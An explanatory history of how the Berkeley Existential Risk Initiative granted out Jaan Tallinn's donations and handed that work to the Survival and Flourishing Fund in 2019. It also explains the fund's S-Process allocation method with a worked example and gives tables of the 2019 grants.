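# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the First Survival and Flourishing Fund Grant Rounds, 2019

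## How BERI granted out Jaan Tallinn's money before 2019

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that supports work on existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017. Its core business is giving free services to university research groups, according to the wiki entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. For its first few years, BERI also granted out Jaan Tallinn's donations to other organisations. In 2019 it handed this work to a new body, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which held its first two grant rounds that year.

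Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune as an early engineer at Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He was BERI's largest donor. According to the EA Forum entry, he had given BERI more than $7 million as of July 2022, compared with more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker.

### Why a donor might give through a charity

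When a donor funds ten small research groups directly, someone has to investigate each group, check that it can legally take the money, and follow up. If the donor instead gives one large sum to a public charity, the charity's staff do that work. The charity legally owns the money and has to answer for its use, and the donor gives up the right to dictate where it goes. In the mission statement from its 2017 tax return, BERI similarly described its main strategy as taking on "ethical and legal responsibility, as a collaborator" for projects that reduce existential risk. Civic Intelligence's profile *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, on a site that republishes charity filings, reproduces the statement.

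A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The charity owns the money the donor puts in, and the account's adviser recommends grants, which the charity pays if it approves them. The adviser needs no staff or charity of their own. Some of BERI's earliest money came from such an account. Critch had asked for $50,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of effective altruist donors, gave $14,838.02, all it had at the time. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the rest, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017). SFF later paid its own grants from a donor-advised fund.

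Form 990, the public return that US charities file with the IRS each year, is the source for much of what outsiders can check about BERI's finances. It gives revenue, expenses and net assets (what the charity owns minus what it owes). Charities that make sizeable grants within the United States also attach the IRS's *Schedule I (Form 990)* (2019), which lists grants to domestic organisations, governments and individuals. Public copies omit donors' names, so the return alone cannot show how much of BERI's income came from Tallinn.

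### A service charity first

BERI began as a service provider for researchers, not a grantmaker. In its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, it offered them administrative, logistical and technical help, and only "occasionally" financial support. Universities are slow to hire and pay, so BERI planned to do small jobs for academics faster than their own departments could. It had already lent a web developer to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and hired an event coordinator for a CHAI conference held outside the university's working hours.

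BERI had a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. It had about $50,000 available, including a $5,000 loan. The executive director was also a full-time AI safety researcher and wanted to spend at most one day a week managing BERI. Open Philanthropy agreed to the main request, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records an award of $403,890 in July 2017 for core staff and the work with CHAI.

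The advantages BERI claimed in that proposal included the ability to make funding decisions quickly and few restrictions on what it could fund, both of which would suit a grantmaker just as well.

### The grants programme

BERI announced its programme of grants to organisations on 25 September 2017. The fullest public chronology of the first months is Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled mostly from BERI's own blog and activity updates. It lists these grants:

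| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does technical research on AI safety | $100,000 |
| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, for a conference on AI, ethics and society | $20,000 |
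| December 2017 | MIRI, during its year-end fundraiser | $100,000 |
| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches methods of clear thinking | $100,000 |
| January 2018 | CFAR, general support to help it buy a permanent venue | $800,000 |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR, for LessWrong 2.0, a rebuilt version of a web forum on rationality and AI | $100,000 |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, for a symposium on trustworthy AI | $5,000 |

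That comes to $1,375,000 in about six months, $1 million of which went to CFAR. The people involved were closely connected. In April 2018, for example, CFAR's Anna Salamon joined BERI as a volunteer to manage a new project, the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative.

Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017, after BERI had awarded its first few grants. Those earlier grants must have had another source, since in the middle of the year BERI had little money beyond what Open Philanthropy had given it for staff and for CHAI. The 2017 tax return also suggests that BERI had other funding. It shows revenue of $8,278,780. Subtracting Tallinn's $5 million, Open Philanthropy's $403,890, the first $50,000 and two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 each that BERI received in December leaves roughly $2.6 million. Timelines Wiki lists no donation that would account for it. Tallinn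 may well have given a good part of it, because he had given more than $7 million in total by 2022, about $2 million more than the December gift, but some or all of that $2 million could equally have come after 2017.

Fewer grants are on public record after March 2018. The largest known one was $600,000 to MIRI, which announced it on 1 April 2019 alongside a larger award from Open Philanthropy (MIRI, 2019). MIRI expected another $600,000 from BERI in early 2020 and had included it in its estimate of its reserves, but the grant came to $300,000 (MIRI, 2020). BERI was therefore still funding at least one organisation after the hand-off to SFF. Neither announcement identifies the donor behind BERI's money.

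Individuals could apply to BERI too. Its call for Project Grants, with a deadline of 30 June, offered up to $300,000 a year for a full-time project, including the applicant's salary and the project's expenses. Smaller projects and smaller time commitments would get less. BERI intended the grants for people who wanted to cut their hours in a current job to work on existential risk, and for people who already had time available. An individual grants competition followed in autumn 2018.

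### Who decided

The 2017 proposal gives the clearest account of how BERI chose what to support. Critch, the executive director, consulted BERI's advisors and vetted every task for its impact and its "replaceability" (whether someone else would do it if BERI did not). This account is only a rough guide to how the grants worked, because it describes BERI's services and predates the grants programme. But Critch was also instrumental in the grants from Tallinn's donations, and nothing in the proposal suggests a panel or a scoring system like SFF's later S-process. Much seems to have depended on Critch's judgement, and he had perhaps a day a week to spare.

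Critch knew this needed some justification. In October 2017, a few weeks after the first grants, he published a post on BERI's blog about growth, ethics and responsiveness, which drew on two essays about "deserving trust" from his personal site. In those essays, he was concerned with whether his actions merited other people's trust, which he distinguished from having a good reputation.

In January 2018 BERI added a formal structure, the BERI Support Fund. Timelines Wiki gives its purpose as more oversight of grantmaking but does not explain how the fund would provide it. The fund's 2018 tax return, as republished by Civic Intelligence, gives a partial answer. The fund was a Type I supporting organisation, a separate charity that furthers another charity's purposes and remains under its control. BERI could appoint a majority of the fund's directors. The fund's stated purposes limited it to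 supporting charities not controlled by any of its donors. It had a conflict-of-interest policy and kept minutes of its meetings.

The fund was a weak check on BERI, though. Critch was president of its three-person board, Raymond Arnold was secretary, and McKenzie Ashkie, the treasurer, had earned $13,079 from BERI that year. None of them spent more than half an hour a week on the fund on average, and BERI did most of its administrative work. The new structure added a second set of financial records and two more people with a vote, but it did not give control of the money to anyone independent of Critch.

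The fund was also slow to start. In 2018 it began some grant investigations but finished none, and it spent $3,984, all on office costs. It had money to spend, since it had received property worth $1,532,801 and sold it for about $19,000 less. The public return omits the donor's name, but it records a gift from a related organisation and lists BERI as the related organisation. The fund's other contributions that year totalled $300, so either BERI supplied the property, which seems more likely, or its gift was at most $300. The fund spent about $1.10 million in 2019. In December 2021 it granted its last $16,680 to BERI and dissolved, according to its final return, also on Civic Intelligence.

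### Spending down one gift

BERI's accounts for these years look like those of a charity that receives one very large gift and then pays it out. The figures below come from the Form 990 data on Civic Intelligence, and the last row combines the figures for the two charities.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERI revenue | $8,278,780 | $1,668,068 | $860,570 |
| BERI expenses | $668,662 | $3,839,522 | $3,505,219 |
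| BERI net assets, end of year | $7,610,118 | $5,438,664 | $2,857,038 |
| Support Fund net assets, end of year | – | $1,509,694 | $749,676 |
| Both charities, end of year | $7,610,118 | $6,948,358 | $3,606,714 |

In 2017 BERI took in over $8 million and spent well under a tenth of it, largely because Tallinn's $5 million arrived in the last month of the year. The grants in the table above account for $470,000 of that year's expenses, or about 70%. In 2018 revenue fell by four fifths while expenses rose almost sixfold, and BERI covered the $2,171,454 deficit from its savings. The deficit was planned, since Tallinn had given the money for BERI to grant out.

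The 2018 figures probably overstate how fast the money was reaching other organisations. If BERI supplied the Support Fund's property, about $1.5 million of BERI's $3.8 million in expenses was a transfer to a sister charity that made no grants that year. The two charities' combined net assets fell by only about $660,000 in 2018. They fell by about $3.3 million in 2019, when BERI gave SFF its first $2 million or so.

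## How BERI handed the grantmaking to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

By late August 2019 BERI had published a notice that it planned to stop making grants to charities from Tallinn's donations. Milan Griffes (2019) linked to it on 27 August in the EA Forum post *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. BERI wrote that the work would go to "one or more other teams and/or processes" separate from itself, but did not name a successor. Critch would oversee the hand-off and probably stay on as an independent advisor to Tallinn's grantmaking. BERI expected Tallinn to keep funding work on existential risk through other grantmakers.

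Within two weeks, on 9 September, Oliver Habryka (2019) announced a grant round that he was helping to run, in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*. He described SFF as a new fund that, as he understood it, was "taking over a significant chunk" of BERI's grantmaking, and he expected the round to give out $1 million to $2 million. SFF opened its next round on 28 January 2020, offering $0.8 million to $1.5 million. By then, according to that round's announcement, SFF had taken over most of BERI's grantmaking.

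BERI's grantmaking overlapped with that of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) during the hand-off. The grants table on SFF's website begins with a round for the third quarter of 2019, so SFF was probably already choosing grants around the time Griffes posted the link. BERI was still funding MIRI in 2020.

### Following the money

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It organises applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give, and it keeps a donor-advised fund, also called SFF, at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that holds such accounts for many donors. According to SFF, its first money was a grant of about $2 million in 2019 from BERI's Organizational Grants Program, which Tallinn's donations had funded. The money took this route:

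1. Tallinn donated to BERI.
2. BERI granted about $2 million to SFF. Legally, the recipient of a grant to a donor-advised fund is the sponsoring charity, here the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.
3. SFF recommended grants from its account, and the foundation paid the ones it approved.
4. The receiving charity spent the money on its own work or on a project that it hosted.

LessWrong 2.0's funding is an example of the change. In early 2018, BERI granted CFAR $100,000 for the site. In the 2019-Q3 round, SFF recommended a $260,000 grant for it, again to CFAR but this time from SFF's donor-advised fund.

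SFF's account can be checked against BERI's tax returns. Schedule I for 2019 should list the $2 million, under the foundation's name rather than SFF's, and Schedule I for 2020 should list any later top-up. Civic Intelligence gives only BERI's totals for those two years, which allow only an indirect check. Impala, a site that aggregates grant data, reports a total of $2.5 million in grants from BERI to the foundation but does not date them.

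BERI's other returns show that nearly all of the $2.5 million must date from 2018 to 2021. BERI spent too little in 2017 for more than a small part of it to date from that year. Its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 list the main US organisations it funded, and the foundation is not among them. SFF got its first money in 2019, so that is the most likely year for most of the $2.5 million.

BERI's 2019 accounts could include a $2 million grant. It would be 57% of the $3.5 million that BERI spent that year and would account for most of the $2.6 million deficit. If BERI also booked its $600,000 grant to MIRI in 2019, about $0.9 million would be left for staff, services and everything else. If it booked the whole $2.5 million that year instead of $2 million, only about $0.4 million would be left. It seems more likely that BERI gave the foundation roughly $2 million in 2019 and the rest later, perhaps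 in 2020, when it still spent $2,804,516 despite having given up most of its grantmaking.

SFF's own grants also suggest a top-up. Its donor-advised fund was the source of $1.8 million in recommended grants over the two 2019 rounds and $1,082,000 over the two 2020 rounds, a total of nearly $0.9 million more than BERI's first grant. Unless many of the recommended grants fell through, somebody put more money into the account. Another $0.5 million from BERI would cover a little over half of the gap. The account may have been nearly empty after 2020, since SFF doesn't list it as the source of any 2021 grants.

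BERI supplied SFF's first money, but there is no evidence that it paid the recipients of the 2019 rounds. In its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), SFF named two Funders, Tallinn and itself, and did not mention BERI.

### Why the work moved

The part of BERI's notice that Griffes quoted gives no reason for the handover, nor does Habryka's announcement of the new fund or SFF's short history of itself. No known statement by Critch or Tallinn addresses the question, so the explanations below are inferences.

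BERI may have handed over the grantmaking to return to its original work of helping university researchers. In January 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant to BERI. Good Ventures, the foundation that lists the award, describes its purpose as helping BERI establish new collaborations. Sawyer Bernath began running BERI the same year, according to the EA Forum's entry on BERI. The timing is consistent with that motive, but BERI could equally have turned to new collaborations because it had given up the grantmaking.

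The new arrangement also suited Tallinn, who gained substantially more control over his giving without having to hire his own staff. When he donated to BERI, BERI decided where the money went. In the 2019-Q4 round he took part as a Funder, so he could choose how much weight to give each evaluator, adjust the final amounts, and fund applicants that the round had not endorsed.

A third possibility is that BERI wanted more people involved in the decisions. Much had depended on Critch's judgement, and the BERI Support Fund had done little to change that. SFF had six evaluators in the 2019-Q4 round, but Critch was one of them. He had also established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its evaluation process. If BERI wanted to make the grantmaking independent of Critch, the hand-off only partly succeeded.

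These three explanations may all be true. The change in BERI's own work has the most direct support, because BERI kept the grants tied to its collaborations and gave up the others.

### Charities and individuals

The notice covered only grants to charities. BERI would continue to administer individual grants that belonged to particular collaborations. It had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund more open competitions like the one it ran in autumn 2018.

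SFF could not have taken over the grants to individuals in any case. Habryka told applicants that they had to be part of an existing charity, start one, or find one to sponsor them. A commenter on his post attributed this largely to the logistical and legal difficulty of sending money to individuals. The donor-advised fund was another obstacle, because US tax law penalises a sponsoring charity that makes grants to individuals from such a fund. SFF kept the rule in its *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020), which required applicants to have charity status or a host that had it.

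Some individuals could still get funding under the rule. An academic could apply through a university, which Critch thought was fine, according to another reply to Habryka. In the first round of 2020, SFF listed $30,000 from Tallinn to support a master's degree in mental health for Griffes, who had posted the link to BERI's notice. Johns Hopkins University was the receiving charity.

A sister body called Survival and Flourishing, later renamed Survival and Flourishing Projects, made smaller grants directly to individuals. According to the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing*, the two bodies shared a mission and leadership and worked closely together but had no formal relationship. They did not always divide grants this way. SFF's table for the second round of 2020 lists "SAF", the sister body's usual abbreviation, as the source of $218,000 for a research scholars programme at the University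 of Oxford.

BERI ended its remaining grants programme in 2022. It reported in its return for that year that it had finished administering its last grants to individuals and had given the leftover money to another organisation for a similar programme. The return lists only two grants to US organisations: $70,125 to CFAR for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and $20,996 to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that hosts projects, for "Survival and Flourishing". The second grant is almost certainly the leftover money. If so, the last of BERI's money for individuals went to SFF's sister body about three years after SFF took over the grants to charities.

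BERI continued to make some grants after the handover. In 2024 it gave $2,062,055 to US organisations and $193,600 to individuals in the US. The largest grant, $1,521,400, went to MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety research. The two co-directors of the MATS programme were on BERI's payroll in 2023, so BERI was apparently passing on money for a project it had previously hosted. The grant was closer to BERI's work hosting projects than to the open grantmaking it had done with Tallinn's donations.

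### Payment routes after 2019

In 2019 SFF both advised an account and organised the rounds. As other donors joined, organising became the larger part of its work. In 2020 Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, funded grants alongside Tallinn and SFF's own account. Donors in an SFF round can send money without using SFF's account, so the round's name does not identify who sent the money.

SFF now describes three routes for its grants. It still has its account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and it occasionally processes recommendations through other donor-advised funds. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a separate company, handles the grants that SFF's Initiative Committee recommends outside the main evaluation process, and occasionally other grants. The company also maintains the software SFF uses to evaluate applicants, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

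One of Tallinn's grants to BERI almost certainly went through Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, rather than through SFF's account. In the first round of 2020, SFF listed $20,000 from Tallinn for BERI's collaboration with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Grantable, which compiles grants from funders' tax returns, lists a 2020 grant of the same amount from Founders Pledge to BERI. Its stated purpose, "general support of BERI/CSER collaboration", is nearly word for word the purpose in SFF's table.

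Larger payments are harder to match. In 2021 Founders Pledge gave BERI $1,596,000, a single figure on the return that covers several purposes, including collaborations with CHAI, CSER and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative that Tallinn had supported in that year's SFF rounds. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave BERI $750,200 in 2020 and $12.9 million in total by 2024, but many donors have accounts at the foundation, so a payment from it is not necessarily an SFF grant.

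### BERI as a grantee

From 2020, BERI received grants itself. The table lists SFF's recommendations for BERI and its named collaborations in 2020, 2021 and the 2026 main round.

| Round | Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-H1 | Tallinn | Collaboration with CSER | $20,000 |
| 2020-H2 | Tallinn | General support | $247,000 |
| 2021-H1 | Tallinn | Collaborations with CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | $848,000 |
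| 2021-H1 | McCaleb | The Oxford and Stanford collaborations | $31,000 |
| 2021-H2 | Tallinn | Collaboration with CHAI | $248,000 |
| 2021-H2 | McCaleb | Collaboration with CHAI | $250,000 |
| 2026 | Tallinn | General support | $221,000 |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | General support | $328,000 |
| 2026 | Tallinn | Collaboration with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley | $57,000 |

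SFF's grants to BERI for 2020 and 2021 total $1,644,000, which is consistent with the EA Forum's entry on BERI, where the total from SFF by July 2022 is given as more than $1.6 million. All but $247,000 was for particular collaborations. SFF planned to disburse that $247,000 as general support in December 2020, and it equaled about an eighth of BERI's revenue that year.

BERI needed new income after the hand-off. It ran another deficit in 2020, of $852,523, and ended the year with about $2 million in net assets. In 2021 it had a surplus of $347,135, its first since 2017.

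In 2026 SFF expected its main round to distribute $63.64 million, about thirty times what BERI had given it to start. Less than 1% of that, $549,000, was general support for BERI. BERI was also the receiving charity for about $2.4 million recommended for five projects it hosted, not counting pledges to match outside donations. More than half of the $2.4 million was for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

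## How the 2019 rounds turned opinions into grant amounts

When BERI gave out Tallinn's money, much depended on Critch's judgment. For the 2019-Q4 round, SFF asked six people to evaluate the applicants and used a spreadsheet to turn their opinions into dollar amounts, a method it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". SFF described the method when it announced the results, but the 2019 spreadsheet does not appear to be public. Accounts of later rounds give some of the missing details, though SFF may have changed the method since 2019.

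### The 2019-Q4 round, step by step

1. SFF invited applications through Habryka's September call, *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*. Applicants wrote a "long form submission" from a Google Docs template. Three days before the deadline, SFF still did not have many applications.
2. Six evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, assessed the applicants. SFF named the five who agreed to it: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka.
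3. The Recommenders put numbers on their opinions. A Recommender's marginal value function for an applicant is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant already has. It normally slopes down, because an organisation spends its first money on what it needs most.
4. The two Funders, Tallinn and SFF, chose how much weight to give each Recommender. They also did this with marginal value functions.
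5. The spreadsheet simulated what the Recommenders would do with the money if the Funders delegated it to them in various proportions.
6. The Funders made some final adjustments.
7. SFF published most of the recommendations before the end of the year.

The published amounts totaled $2.01 million, just above the planned maximum of $2 million. Each amount is a multiple of $10,000, so someone probably rounded the spreadsheet's results.

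SFF explained steps 3 and 4 more clearly a year later, in its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). Each Recommender specified a curve for every application and adjusted it after talking to the others. The Funders specified and adjusted similar curves for deferring to each Recommender. The 2019 round probably worked similarly, since SFF mentioned "initial and final versions" of the Recommenders' inputs then too.

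Neither announcement explains what happens when two Recommenders like the same applicant. Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender in 2021 and 2024, described the same rule for both of those rounds. According to *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024), the software cycles through the Recommenders. On each turn, it gives $1,000 of a Recommender's money to the applicant that Recommender values most, given what all applicants have received so far.

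### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that Recommender A directs $60,000, Recommender B directs $40,000, and three organisations have applied. The table shows how much each Recommender values the next dollar to each applicant. The letters x, y and z are the applicants' totals so far from both Recommenders, in thousands of dollars.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10 − x/10 | 6 − y/10 | 0 |
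| Recommender B | 0 | 8 − y/10 | 5 − z/10 |

A gives to X first. B gives only to Y until Y has $30,000. At that point B values Y's next dollar at 5, the same as Z's first, so B splits the remaining $10,000 equally between them. Y ends up with $35,000 and Z with $5,000.

A gives the whole $60,000 to X. Once X has $40,000, A values X's next dollar at 6, the same as Y's first dollar, and might have started giving to Y. But Y already has $35,000 from B by then, so A values Y's next dollar at only 2.5.

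Neither Recommender could do better by moving a dollar. A's last dollar to X was worth 4 to A, and it would be worth 2.5 at Y and nothing at Z. B's last dollars to Y and Z were each worth 4.5 to B, and would be worth nothing at X. Z gets its $5,000 even though A gives it no value, because B controlled that money.

The result depends on each Recommender responding to the other's spending as it happens. If A had to spend everything first, A would give $50,000 to X and $10,000 to Y. B could then bring Y up to $40,000 and still have $10,000 for Z, so B would gain by letting A pay for part of Y. In this example, taking turns in small steps removes that advantage.

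The Funders' curves work the same way, but they value money by who directs it. Take a Funder with $100,000 who values the next dollar at 10 − a/10 if A directs it and at 8 − b/10 if B does, where a and b are the amounts A and B already direct, in thousands of dollars. The two values are equal when A directs $20,000 more than B, which gives the 60:40 split above. If the Funder trusted B more and reversed the split, X would get $40,000, Y $45,000 and Z $15,000, so Z's grant would triple without the Funder having any opinion about Z.

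Of the 20 organisations that SFF announced in the actual round, nine received money from both Funders, five only from SFF and six only from Tallinn. Different weights on the Recommenders could explain the differences between the two Funders' lists, but so could the final adjustments.

### Why one enthusiast is enough

SFF designed the process to favour applicants that at least one Recommender was excited about, whether or not the others agreed. It warned readers that the results did not represent the group's "average" opinion.

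Averaging the Recommenders' curves would have changed the grants in the example. Suppose A and B pooled the $100,000 and followed the average of their curves, weighted 60% to A and 40% to B. X would get $57,500, Y $42,500 and Z nothing. Y, which both Recommenders like, would gain $7,500, while Z would lose its whole grant because only B sees any value in it.

SFF did not say in its 2019 announcement why it preferred enthusiasm to agreement. One argument for this preference is that a few very successful projects may account for most of the good that grants do, and those projects often look doubtful to most people beforehand. Zvi complained in 2024 that it was still hard to get people to take enough risks. A commenter on *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, his essay about the 2021 round, argued that group decisions tend to reduce variance, but someone who is losing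 should want more variance.

There is also a technical argument, which I think is underrated in discussions of the S-Process.

One Recommender's 8 need not mean the same as another's, and Zvi noted in the 2021 essay that there was no clear relation between his numbers and anyone else's. If A multiplied every value in the example by ten, turn-taking would give the same result, because A only compares A's own numbers. Under the pooled average, X's grant would rise from $57,500 to about $68,000, even though A's relative preferences hadn't changed. Anyone averaging the curves must therefore put them on a common scale first.

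The main danger is that one Recommender can fund something harmful by misjudging it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can each act alone, the more likely at least one of them will misjudge a bad idea. If each of six Recommenders independently had a 5% chance of badly overrating a harmful project, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one did so. The curves don't help much, because a Recommender who thinks Z is useless and one who thinks it is dangerous both give it nothing. Zvi suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values that the others could see.

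Discussion reduces this danger. In 2021, some Recommenders initially wanted to fund several organisations that others considered harmful, and many of those organisations received no money. In 2019, the Funders could also step in when they made their final adjustments. Both safeguards require a critic to persuade either the Recommender who favours the grant or the Funder, so they are weaker than a rule that counts objections.

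A second drawback is that broad support counts for little. If three Recommenders each think an organisation could use the same $1 million, it may receive no more than if only one of them did. SFF later addressed this with a "synthetic mean Recommender", described in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) as a simulated participant that used the equally weighted average of everyone's curves. The average accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in that round, or about 9%. Three organisations, the Future Society, Pour Demain and History Lab, received recommendations based on the average alone. SFF did not mention anything like it in 2019.

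Relying on champions also helps applicants whom a Recommender already knows. In 2024 Zvi had well over 100 charities to evaluate and read most applications only once. He was most confident when he could verify excellent work himself or when someone he trusted was involved or vouched for the project. He acknowledged that this disadvantaged outsiders and doubted that he had corrected for it enough. The 2019 Recommenders may have had more time for each applicant, since few had applied by early October, but the final number of applications is not public.

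The shape of the curves can also bias grants toward applicants who request more money. In 2021 a Recommender set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would stop being useful, and how the curve bent in between. Suppose the first dollar to each of two applicants is valued at 10, and both curves are straight lines that reach zero at the amount requested. A Recommender who stops giving when the value falls to 5 would give $50,000 to the applicant who asked for $100,000 and $250,000 to the one who asked for $500,000. By 2024 Recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces, which made it easy to value the first $100,000 highly and the rest hardly at all. It is not known whether the 2019 spreadsheet had this problem.

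### The veto

Any Recommender in the 2019-Q4 round could block the group's public endorsement of a grant. A block kept the grant off the published list but did not stop a Funder from making it. In the worked example, A could keep Z off the list, and Z could still get its $5,000.

The list is therefore an incomplete record of the grants that resulted from the round. SFF promised to list all of its own grants on its homepage eventually, but said it would not label the unendorsed ones as S-Process grants. The homepage table has the same 14 SFF grants for 2019-Q4 as the announcement, so there is no visible sign that anyone vetoed an SFF grant. SFF did not promise to list all of Tallinn's grants, so he could have made others that nobody outside the round knows about.

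The veto let Recommenders avoid seeming to approve of grants they opposed, but it hid those grants from the public. It also meant that not using the veto looked like approval. SFF still had the veto in the second half of 2020, but the Recommenders in Zvi's 2021 round unanimously gave it up. Had they kept it, he would have felt obliged to use it against one organisation to avoid seeming to endorse it. Without the veto, the group could publish everything and nobody had to answer for the others' choices. SFF's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* even included controversial grants that some Recommenders wanted to disendorse publicly.

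### Overlapping roles

Critch had set up SFF and was a Recommender in a round that it helped fund. According to SFF's website, he had also co-founded CFAR, and the round recommended grants to CFAR from both Funders.

This does not show that Critch directed money to CFAR. SFF did not publish each Recommender's choices, and any of the other five could have been CFAR's champion. SFF also did not say who set its own weights as a Funder. Recommenders were free to publish their own inputs if they protected applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who wanted it, so the people involved could still clear this up.

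Alex Zhu also had an overlapping role. He left the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2020, according to the fund's *September 2020* (2020), so he was apparently still helping to run it while he evaluated applicants for another fund in the same field. That could have been useful, since he would have known many of the applicants, but it also meant two funders were relying on the same person's judgement. Outsiders cannot check whether the sixth Recommender had overlapping roles.

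No conflict-of-interest rule for the 2019 rounds is on public record. SFF may have had an informal one, but its announcement does not mention any. By 2021, Recommenders declared their conflicts and the group voted on them. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not join the discussion or fund the organisation. Zvi had to recuse himself from Lightcone Infrastructure and believed that this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

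A conflict-of-interest rule matters more in the S-Process than in a committee that votes, because a single Recommender with a conflict can get an organisation funded. Applying the rule also does little harm, since another Recommender who likes the organisation can fund it instead.

### The 2019-Q3 round

Much less is known about how SFF ran its first round. SFF's table lists six grants for 2019-Q3, all from its own donor-advised fund, but there is no known separate announcement, list of Recommenders or call for applications. SFF or participants in the round would still need to confirm how it worked.

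SFF describes the table as a list of grants it recommended through the S-Process and its Initiative Committee. Read literally, this means the 2019-Q3 grants went through one of the two. But the description covers every round up to 2026, and whoever wrote it may not have had the first round in mind.

The Q3 grants probably did not come from the applications that Habryka invited in September. His call linked to the 2019-Q4 round, and the third quarter ended four days before the deadline. In *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March 7th* (2020), he referred to "the last round in September", which fits the Q4 call, and he did not mention an earlier one. Three of the six projects (CFAR, the Future of Life Institute and LessWrong 2.0) had already received grants from BERI, so SFF may have started with organisations it knew, without an open call.

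## What the two 2019 rounds recommended, and to whom

SFF's two 2019 rounds produced 35 published recommendations, totalling $2,890,000, for 22 organisations and projects. SFF's donor-advised fund provided $1.8 million and Tallinn provided the other $1.09 million. Every grant was for general support, so the recipients could decide how to spend the money, whereas BERI had often paid for something more specific, such as a conference.

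### The third quarter

The main grants table on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website gives the amounts for the first round's six grants.

| Recipient | What it did | Amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Advice on careers that do a lot of good | $280,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism, USA |
| LessWrong 2.0 | Web forum on rationality and AI | $260,000 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) |
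| Future of Life Institute | Work on the dangers of powerful technologies | $130,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| CFAR | Training in clear thinking | $110,000 | CFAR |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | Research on threats such as AI and nuclear war | $60,000 | Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Research on existential risk | $40,000 | University of Cambridge |
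| **Total** | | **$880,000** | |

These were large grants for the field. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) reports a round of almost the same size, $875,150, divided among 21 grantees. Its average grant was about $42,000, compared with $147,000 for SFF. The grants were smaller partly because the Long-Term Future Fund could support individuals, who usually need less than organisations.

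### The fourth quarter

The second round was more than twice as large as the first and spread much more widely. The table combines the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced, 14 from SFF and 15 from Tallinn.

| Recipient | What it did | SFF | Tallinn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity Research Institute | Research on extending healthy life | $160,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 |
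| Ought | Research on using machine learning to help people reason | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| CFAR | Training in clear thinking | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Median Group | Research on AI and catastrophic risk | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Topos Institute | Applied mathematics | – | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Plans for feeding people after a global catastrophe | $10,000 | $130,000 | $140,000 |
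| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | $40,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| AI Impacts | Research on how AI may develop | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| OAK (Optimizing Awakening and Kindness) | Monastic community | $100,000 | – | $100,000 |
| APPG for Future Generations | Cross-party group in the UK Parliament | – | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| CSER | Research on existential risk | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
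| Charter Cities Institute | Promotion of new cities with their own rules | $60,000 | – | $60,000 |
| The Future Society | Work on AI governance | – | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | Models of competition in AI development | $50,000 | – | $50,000 |
| Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub | Community centre | – | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society | Academic conference | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
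| Earth Law Center | Advocacy of legal rights for nature | $30,000 | – | $30,000 |
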